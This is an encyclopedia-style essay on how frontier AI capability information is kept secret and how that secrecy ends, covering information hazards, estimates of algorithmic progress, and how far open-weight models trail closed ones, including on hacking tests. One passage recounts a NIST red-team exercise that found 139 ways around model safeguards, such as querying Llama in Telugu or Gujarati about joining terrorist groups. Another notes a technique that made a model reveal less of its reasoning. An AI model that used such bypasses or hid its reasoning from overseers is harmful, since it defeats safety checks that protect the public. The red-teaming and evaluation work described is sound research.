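# Secrecy and disclosure of frontier AI capability information

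## What frontier AI information is kept secret, and how secrecy ends

A company that trains an advanced AI system usually learns what the system can do before outsiders do. It also holds the information others would need to build a similar system: the design, the training data, the cost and the finished model. Much of this is ordinary commercial property, like that guarded by drug makers and chip designers. Some of it affects public safety, because a system that finds software flaws can help people exploit those flaws as well as fix them.

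The developer generally decides, at least at first, who else learns of a capability. By contrast, US law treats nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, under a category called Restricted Data. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes AI systems that are considerably more advanced than any publicly available and stay inside company laboratories, where policymakers and outside auditors can't see what dangers they may pose. Governments sometimes learn of a capability early too, either from the developer or through their own tests.

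### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "frontier AI" in roughly this sense, but there is no agreed threshold for what counts. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several definitions in use. Some compare a model's ability with that of other models, some also consider the severity of the risk, and some are based on the computing power used in training. It also notes that some critics call the term hype. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed computing threshold, because the boundary shifts as the technology advances. The choice of definition matters for secrecy because a developer can calculate computing power before training starts, whereas nobody knows a model's abilities until someone has tested it, and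 the developer usually tests first.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating point operations, or FLOP. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, but developers can waste it, so the figure is only a rough guide to capability.

Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a portable hard drive. This is why the US research organisation RAND (2024) urged developers to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access.

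A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, at which a developer or government says extra safeguards are needed. Developers write these thresholds into safety frameworks, typically as if-then commitments to take specified measures if a model reaches the threshold. A test result near a threshold is itself sensitive because it shows what the model can nearly do.

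### Six kinds of information

The least detailed secret is that a capability exists, and this can be disclosed without the details. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency announced that leading AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting some encryption systems in current use, but it did not describe them. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* quotes the head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, who confirmed a briefing and said he could not yet share the details.

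A developer may also keep quiet about how much compute a capability took, since a rival could use the figure to plan its budget. Published figures can mislead. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported $5.6 million for the final training run of its V3 model, which excluded earlier research and experiments. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares this figure with analysts' estimates that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The first figure covers one run and the second covers machines used for many runs, and an imitator starting from nothing would probably spend an amount between the two.

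Developers also keep their methods secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing for RAND, use the term algorithmic insights for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems materially better or cheaper. Some apply before or during training, such as a new model design or a better way of cleaning data. Others apply to a model that already exists, such as software that lets it use tools. According to The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, a recent technique improved the performance of OpenAI's Astra model but also meant that the model would reveal less of its reasoning. A training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while a useful trick may take only a few sentences to explain. Participants in a RAND workshop thought that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design on which today's language models are based, could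 leak in casual conversation at a party.

Weights are easier to locate than methods because they are stored in files. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their leading models but keep the weights private. It is uncertain how secure those weights are. RAND has published five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker, from amateurs at level one to the best-resourced states at level five. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a December 2026 Financial Times report that placed the leading laboratories at or just below level three, based on two unnamed sources. Reuters could not confirm the report.

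A dangerous output is something a model has produced, such as a description of a software flaw, rather than information about the model. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* cites serious flaws in PHP, a common programming language, as a case of AI exposing weaknesses in widely used software. Until the software's maintainers fix such a flaw and users install the fix, an attacker who obtains a full description of it can exploit it without AI.

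The last kind of information kept secret is evaluation results and test methods, which include what testers asked a model to do, how they asked, and how it responded. In October 2024, about 40 researchers took part in an exercise under a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. One was to use Telugu or Gujarati to ask Llama, Meta's language model, about joining terrorist groups. NIST never published the report on the exercise. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* cites people familiar with the matter who attributed this to a wish to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. If they are right, test results are not always withheld for safety reasons.

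### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied much of the vocabulary for arguing about such secrets. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He catalogues the ways true information can do harm, but leaves open how often it does so and how the harm compares with the benefits of open knowledge. His catalogue can therefore help a developer identify what harm a finding might cause, but it cannot settle whether to publish it.

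In Bostrom's classification, a data hazard comes from specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without such detail. A well-prepared team that hears of using fission to make a bomb may work out the rest. Bostrom adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make a successful imitation more likely. An attention hazard arises even when the information is already public, because someone who wants to do harm has countless avenues to search, and a prominent warning about one of them shortens the search.

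The remaining two are less obvious. A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy without anyone spelling it out, such as the way a firm organises its work. A rival that hires a few of a laboratory's managers may acquire its habits along with its secrets. A signalling hazard comes from what an act of communication reveals about the person or organisation behind it. An AI developer creates one when it abruptly restricts a model or stops publishing on a subject, because observers can then guess at what it has found.

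| Information | Main type of hazard | What a recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|
| That a capability exists | Idea, attention | A method, and the means to carry it out |
| How much compute it takes | Idea | A method, hardware and staff |
| The method | Idea if it is brief, data if it is detailed, template if it lies in how a team works | Compute, training data and staff |
| The weights | Data | Hardware on which to run the model |
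| A dangerous output | Data | A target that is still vulnerable |
| Evaluation results and test methods | Attention; data where they include working attacks | Access to the model or a similar one |

Signalling has no row because it can accompany any of the six. Silence or a small edit can set it off. In late November 2026 an organiser of a cryptography workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology changed a session's title from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". The Straits Times reports that the change fed existing online speculation that an American laboratory had broken RSA-2048, an encryption algorithm on which much of banking depends. Germany's cybersecurity agency looked into the rumour, which appears to have been wrong. The organiser's motive is unknown, but the sequence fits Bostrom's remark that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire, because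 people who notice the concealment infer that what is hidden is valuable.

### Who is told

Most of these secrets are disclosed only in part or in stages. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages in June 2026. The company presented the model's capabilities to the US government before the launch, then, at the government's request, limited access to a small group of vetted partners and postponed the full public launch. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* notes that OpenAI shared the partners' details with the authorities but did not publish their names.

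Six audiences recur in the debate, and each has a use for different information:

- The public can weigh the risks of a technology and press for rules, and generally needs to know what models can do more than how developers build them.
- A regulator checks whether a developer has kept its obligations, for which it needs test results and records of decisions.
- A security agency looks for threats to the state and may want working detail, including the dangerous output itself.
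- Rival developers can check their own models for the same danger. They are also the audience most able to exploit a method, and Bostrom lists the strengthening of a competitor as a hazard in its own right.
- Vetted defenders are people who can repair a weakness before attackers find it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) proposes preferential access for national cybersecurity agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders, and objects to a system in which defenders depend on one firm's voluntary disclosure.
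- Outside auditors test the developer's claims.

How much detail auditors receive is as contentious as whether they get access at all. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of disclosure for each type of model information. An evaluator might receive only a high-level account of the company's internal tests at the minimal level, and might see the full design of the software around the model at the comprehensive level. That software can greatly change what the model achieves, but its design would expose trade secrets and help an attacker if it leaked.

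The timing of disclosure can also vary. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a four-step ladder for safety research. On one step, researchers share weights, prompts or test records with vetted outsiders who try to reproduce the result. On another, they publicly register that they are withholding something and why, then release it once the risk has fallen. The proposal draws on the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and data on adverse events but keep secret how they make the drug. The comparison works best for test results and less well when just knowing that a finding exists is dangerous, because registering a restriction reveals that there is something to restrict.

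### Knowing that, knowing how, and being able to afford it

Someone who learns a secret about AI may still be far from having the capability, which requires knowing that it is possible, knowing how to build it, and paying to build it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who obtained the technique before publication could have helped their employer improve every language model it was able to train, but would not have gained a usable model. An employer without compute, data and engineers could not have trained any models, though it might have sold the technique to someone better equipped.

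Stolen weights bypass much of this sequence. The thief needs neither the method nor the training budget and pays only for machines to run the model. GPT-3, at 350 gigabytes, would have fit on five processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. People who could never have trained a model can still get results from it if they have access, even without the weights. Anthropic says its Claude Mythos Preview model, working under a researcher who did not specialize in that branch of cryptography, found an improved attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, for about $100,000 in usage fees (The Decoder, *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*).

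Secrecy ends in four main ways. First, hardware and methods improve until many more actors can afford to reproduce the capability. Second, someone leaks or steals the information. For example, a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system exposed details of system design (The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*). Third, another group independently discovers the same thing. Fourth, the holder discloses the information, by choice or because a law requires it.

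These routes overlap, and outsiders often cannot tell which one a rival took to catch up. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) attributed the speed of Chinese AI companies partly to distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. She considered several other factors at least as important, including the companies' own innovation, and warned against policy that assumes theft explains everything.

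Secrecy also ends at different speeds for the three stages. A rumour or a product launch can reveal in a day that a capability exists. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that a method may give its inventor an advantage for a few weeks or for years, depending on how soon someone else finds it or something better replaces it. Bostrom conjectured, with weapons in mind, that secrets may leak faster as the leader's advantage grows, so a country might be unable to keep a secret lead of more than about one generation of technology over its rivals.

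Cost weakens as a barrier more gradually. The compute needed for a given level of performance has been falling for years. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how each fall in cost makes the capability worth the price to more actors, so controls can weaken even when nobody changes the policy. Export limits and similar measures then delay access only for a limited period. Sytsma would use that time to build safeguards around the other things needed to turn an AI capability into harm, such as laboratory equipment and materials for a biological weapon, which may stay scarce after the models become cheap.

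## How algorithmic progress lowers the compute a capability needs

The cost of training a model to a given level falls because chips deliver more operations per dollar and because better methods and data let a developer reach that level with fewer operations. The second trend is called algorithmic progress, and by most estimates it is the faster of the two. Researchers express it as a yearly factor. At 3× a year, a result that takes 10²⁵ FLOP of training today would take about a third of that in twelve months. A developer could instead use the same amount of compute to train a better model, roughly equal to what the old methods would have produced with three times as much.

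The rate of algorithmic progress matters for secrecy because cost can remain a barrier after the knowledge has spread. How long the barrier lasts depends mostly on this rate, which researchers have measured poorly.

### How researchers estimate the rate

The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 3× a year. It is based on models published between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The data end before developers began training models to reason at length before answering, so the figure is better read as a record of past progress than as a forecast. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in February 2026, the 2024 paper's lead author, Anson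 Ho, gives the estimate a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×, based on updated data. He also takes seriously an objection from another researcher, Parker Whitfill, that the statistical model treated all laboratories as having equally good software at any given time. That assumption is false and could bias the result in either direction.

A further difficulty is that most tests of AI ability become too easy within a year or two, so no single test can track models for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 test scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it, and the expected score follows an S-shaped curve on either side of that point. They then related capability to training compute:

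capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the gain from using more compute, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. Comparing models of different sizes within each of three Llama generations isolates k, because models of the same generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, which cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

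Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which is estimated from three families of four models each. Using Llama 2 alone gives a rate of 4×, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×. The full range is from 1× (no progress) to 50×.

A third estimate is much higher because it measures a different kind of progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation whose governance team studies how states could restrict AI development. Scher distinguishes frontier progress, which is how much algorithmic advances improve the best models, from catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for an already demonstrated capability falls. Catch-up is the relevant rate for the spread of a dangerous capability. It can be faster than frontier progress because followers can train on the leader's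 outputs and know that the goal is reachable.

Scher took several score levels on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope was a 16× reduction in required compute per year. A weighted average, with weights he chose by judgement, was 57×, which he rounds to 60×. The results for individual levels ranged from about 2× to almost 30,000×, a spread wide enough to cast doubt on the method. Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

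A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had driven the result, since any successor would look efficient next to them. The commenter withdrew the claim after Scher removed both models and got a weighted average of 44×, while the median stayed at 16×. Removing them does not answer two other objections, that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to do well on tests and that reasoning models shift some compute from training to use. The commenter still agreed that 3× a year was too low for catch-up progress, and gave a forecast implying that the compute needed would fall about 13× in a year. The median therefore deserves more weight than the 60× in the title.

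Ho's own best guess, counting all stages of training, is now about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. To support a rate of several times a year, he compares two OpenAI models. gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which implies 2× to 5× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists other figures near the low end, including a guess of 4× by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and about 3×, which researchers inferred from the falling prices of open models.

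Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest recent figure for algorithmic progress, about 1.6× a year with training data and model size held fixed. This doesn't directly contradict the higher figures, because it excludes gains from better data. Ho suspects that most of the improvement comes from data, as developers have moved from raw web text to heavily filtered, often synthetic material aimed at the tasks they care about.

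### Gains that grow with scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. They say they lack the data to test this. If the assumption is wrong, a rate of progress measured on the largest models will overstate what a small laboratory gains.

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models and removed improvements one at a time, then in combination. Together, all the changes they tested, from the older LSTM design to a modern Transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at small scale. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total stayed below 100×. The 2024 paper had estimated a gain of about 22,000× from 2012 to 2023.

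Scale explains much of the difference. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9× to 29× as the researchers set a more demanding performance target, which took more compute to reach. They extrapolated the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360×. The move to the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period may have been only about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give in ten years.

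These results weaken the idea that the compute needed for training falls at the same pace for everyone. They also suggest that some of the measured progress came from spending more on a few old ideas, and that this progress would therefore slow if spending stopped growing. But the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the level to which the researchers applied the results, and they ran no experiments on data. Ho also points out that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

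### The access effect and the performance effect

Falling costs help the leader as well as the followers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes this with a simple model. An actor invests an amount of money i, which hardware converts into a compute budget, b = f_h(i). Algorithms convert that budget into performance, p = f_a(b), so the investment buys performance p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve over time.

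Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of this improvement. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less investment, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys better performance. Their examples of the access effect include an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

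Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget, to show when each gains access to a capability. The capability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance, which none of the three can reach at first. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches that level first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor can train models that perform even better, and may have found a second capability that the others can't yet reach.

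The same argument applies to dangerous capabilities. If a capability needs high general performance, the actor with the largest budget will usually be the first to train a model that has it, but may not notice. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some dangerous capabilities may be discovered only after release, when malicious users also have access. The developer may then learn of the capability too late to keep it secret.

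Large developers have strengthened their lead by raising their spending faster than others and by making discoveries that they do not share. But once a model does a task about as well as anyone needs, further gains matter little, and followers catch up. Some dangerous capabilities may also first appear outside the large developers because they need little compute. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, three orders of magnitude less than GPT-3. A biological design tool of that size could first appear in a university laboratory, and no large developer would have advance warning.

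### How many years a gap in compute lasts

The access effect can be turned into a rough estimate of time. Let C be the training compute that a capability needs today and B the compute that an actor can afford today. Each year algorithmic progress divides the requirement by g, and cheaper hardware multiplies what the same money buys by h. After t years the capability needs C/gᵗ and the actor can afford B × hᵗ. The actor can pay for it when the two are equal, which gives:

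t = ln(C/B) / ln(g × h)

Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a second actor can afford 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about sixteen times the compute used for GPT-3. The gap is a factor of 100. If hardware prices stay constant, h is 1 and the wait depends only on g.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites a gain in computing performance per dollar of about 1.3× a year. Pilz and colleagues cite an older finding that the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, or 1.41× a year. The table uses both rates.

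| Basis for g | g | Years at h = 1 | Years at h = 1.3 | Years at h = 1.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 3 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| MIRI, median for catch-up | 16 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| MIRI, weighted average for catch-up | 60 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Cheaper chips shorten the wait noticeably only when algorithmic progress is slow. They shorten it by about ten months when progress is 3× a year, and by less than one month when it is 60× a year.

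The wait depends on the logarithm of the gap, so it grows much more slowly than the gap itself. With h = 1, an actor with a tenth of the budget, 5 × 10²³ FLOP, would wait 6.3 years instead of 4.2 at g = 3, and 1.7 years instead of 1.1 at g = 60. An actor who can also raise more money each year would wait less, since growth in spending has the same effect in the formula as h.

### What makes the wait longer or shorter

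The calculation assumes that outsiders learn better methods as soon as they exist, but Pilz and colleagues conclude that advances increasingly spread only through leaks or parallel invention. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023. An outsider cut off from new methods has a lower g than the leader. If the outsider learns and invents nothing, g is 1 and only hardware progress shortens the wait, which in the example is about 17.5 years at h = 1.3.

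Real outsiders are unlikely to be in that position, since every serious developer makes some discoveries of its own. It is more plausible that methods spread but good training data do not. If Gundlach's 1.6× fairly estimates what methods alone contribute, the wait at h = 1.3 would be 6.3 years. Secrecy about data may therefore delay others at least as much as secrecy about algorithms, although it gets less attention.

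Scher's figures cover a period when leading laboratories were already publishing little, so they reflect what followers learned or invented under those conditions. Applying a further discount for secrecy to the higher rates would therefore be a mistake. The figures exclude many proprietary models, because Scher could include only models with usable compute estimates.

If future improvements work best in very large runs, an actor with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP gains less from them than the leader does, and g falls again. This effect is probably strongest for individuals and small academic groups. A budget of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is hundreds of times the compute level at which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimated a gain of 3,360×, so an actor with that budget would have benefited from most of the large historical gains.

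An actor can also shorten the wait by reducing the training it needs, for example by letting a model compute for longer when it answers. Gundlach and colleagues relay an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth about ten times as much pre-training compute, though it made models more expensive to run. In the example, a tenfold saving shrinks the gap from 100 to 10, which halves the wait at any value of g and h. The saving is available only if the original model did not already use the same technique. The higher running cost matters less to someone who needs a single dangerous answer than to someone running a service.

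An actor can also start from a model that someone else has trained. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. At that ratio, a 100-fold gap shrinks to about threefold, and at g = 3 and h = 1 the wait falls from 4.2 years to one. DistilBERT was a small language model from an earlier period, so the ratio may not hold for today's frontier models. Distillation also can't begin until the actor has access to the outputs of a stronger model that already has the ability. Where developers release weights, the actor doesn't need to repeat the original training, and the wait depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier.

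These savings apply only with the lower estimates of g. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation, but Scher's catch-up rates already include distillation and reasoning training, so subtracting the savings again would count the same gain twice.

The formula also treats a capability as a benchmark score. A model that matches an older one on tests may be worse at the dangerous task itself, particularly if its developer tuned it for the tests. The formula covers only the final training run, but a newcomer must also pay for staff, failed experiments and data. The times in the table are therefore closer to the earliest plausible dates than to predictions.

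### Whether the fall can be slowed

Since researchers need compute to test new methods, governments might slow algorithmic progress by limiting the compute available for research. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, examined how much difference such limits would have made. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. From the original paper on each one, he totaled the operations in the experiments and recorded the capacity of the hardware. He then counted how many would have fit under various compute caps.

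Many of the innovations took very little compute to develop. The published experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, less than a seven-thousandth of the compute later used for GPT-3. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and needed only brief tests, though sometimes on a lot of hardware. Either a cap at GPT-2's training compute or a cap of eight H100s, a type of high-end AI chip, would have blocked only about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival states.

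The compute needed to develop algorithmic innovations is rising, however. Among innovations that used a meaningful amount of compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5× a year and hardware capacity about 2.1×. If those trends hold until 2028, the median innovation will need around 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. A compute cap at that level might have a real effect, and it would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

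The count leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work needed to confirm that an idea holds up at scale, so the total compute used was higher. But researchers working under a cap would economise, and some would have reached the same result with less. Barnett also had no access to the internal methods of closed laboratories, and he did not study post-training.

A larger problem is that the method counts every innovation equally. If two changes account for most of the gain, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate, whether a cap would have blocked those two matters much more than whether it would have blocked half the list. A modest cap would have allowed the Transformer's original experiments, but much of its value appeared only when developers trained larger models. A literature review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest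 historical advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A cap on all large training runs could therefore slow progress more than Barnett's count suggests, by keeping people from discovering which small ideas become important at scale. It would do little about ideas that are already proven and public.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers an international agreement that governments might later use to halt or slow AI development. It would prohibit training above a compute threshold, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and let states verify one another's compliance. Algorithmic progress undermines such an agreement by reducing the compute needed to train dangerous models. Governments must keep lowering the threshold, and small, unmonitored clusters become sufficient to train these models. At the limit, a single consumer graphics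 card might be enough. Any law that attaches duties to a fixed number of FLOP has a similar weakness.

Barnett classifies continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because people can't unlearn a published method. Hidden chips, by contrast, are difficult to recover but can in principle be found. He therefore argues that a halt lasting more than a few months would probably require restrictions on some AI research as well as on training. Inspectors could track researchers and interview them regularly, and a secret programme would be easier to notice because the number of people able to advance the frontier is still fairly small. But enforcement would be hard because researchers can move to states that refuse to cooperate, and monitoring researchers would fail if AI systems could do the research themselves.

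Barnett prefers preventing the training of dangerous models to containing them afterwards. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, and a developer cannot prove to a rival state that it has deleted every copy. He wants governments to start now by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, requiring developers to report capabilities and developing ways to monitor hardware. He argues that waiting for a clear signal is risky because nobody knows when it will be too late for such measures.

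The case for urgency depends heavily on the rate of progress. His paper cites a range of 3× to 60× a year without settling on a rate, and it gives little weight to the possibility that halting larger training runs would itself slow progress. Even the slow end of the range leaves little time for the hardware measures. At 3× a year, with hardware improving by 1.3×, the actor in the earlier example could afford the capability after 3.4 years. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports an estimate that chips able to meter their own computation would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in all.

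## How long rivals and open models take to catch up

Cost estimates give the earliest date at which a follower could have a capability. To find out when followers actually got it, researchers usually measure the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an equally capable open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Open weights are a natural end point because nobody can control who uses the capability once they are released.

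### General ability

Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, to measure how far open-weight models trail the frontier. In October 2025, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of three months since January 2023. It repeated the analysis for January to late May 2026 and found an average lag of four months.

For each day in the 2026 period, the researchers took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. To test significance, they resampled the benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and treated the two models as level if the open one came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is generous to open models. If the open model's central score had to be higher than the closed model's,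 the average lag would be six months.

The choice of rule affects the result for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026. Its central score was 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored about 153. On central scores, closed models had therefore passed Kimi K2.6's level at least five months before its release. But each score has a margin of error of several points, so the two models could count as level under a looser rule.

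The gap in points also suggests a lag longer than four months. Open models were on average 8 points behind, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Open models probably take six or seven months to match closed ones outright, although the two become hard to tell apart on these tests after four months.

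Even the longer figure may be too short, since Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, on nine benchmarks in five fields and placed it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI had kept two of the benchmarks private.

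### Hacking ability

The average lag across many subjects may differ from the lag in one dangerous ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese company Z.ai), with closed models released earlier. It estimates that the open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months.

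One of the two kinds of test AISI used was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. The tasks ranged from novice level to work for people with more than ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

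The other tests were cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must complete a long attack on its own. One is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking even then. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than AISI's range of 4 to 7 months.

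AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. A model that stalls may lack the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan, and the results do not show which. The ranges also have no defenders. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

Estimates of how far GLM-5.2 lags behind the frontier vary by a factor of two depending on the test. CAISI found it similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched it with the more recent GPT-5.4 on a general index run by the company Artificial Analysis.

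| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with a similar result | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| Overall assessment (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

It is unclear whether the lag in hacking is shrinking. AISI had measured 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so its July 2026 result suggests that the lag had shrunk. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, trailed by 6 to 7 months on a hacking version of the index. The two organisations use different tests, so the later estimate may not mean that the lag has grown again.

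AISI had also warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. A later joint test by AISI and CAISI suggests that open models were still well behind. It used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scored how far each model got towards a working attack. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 as the best open-weight model with a score of 32%, according to CAISI.

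All of these studies measure past lags, using the age of the closed model that an open model has just matched. A government can't learn from them how long today's best closed model will stay ahead. Researchers can measure that lead only once a follower has caught up, which may take longer than usual after a large jump in capability.

### Running a model on a consumer graphics card

Running the largest open models requires specialised machines. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that frontier performance takes 6 to 12 months to reach models that run on a single gaming card, the Nvidia RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500.

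The researchers calculated that the largest model that fits in the card's memory has about 40 billion weights, assuming that the user compresses each weight to about four bits and leaves room for a text of 8,000 tokens, or word fragments. They then fitted one trend line to the best models below that limit and another to the best models of any size, and took the average distance between the lines.

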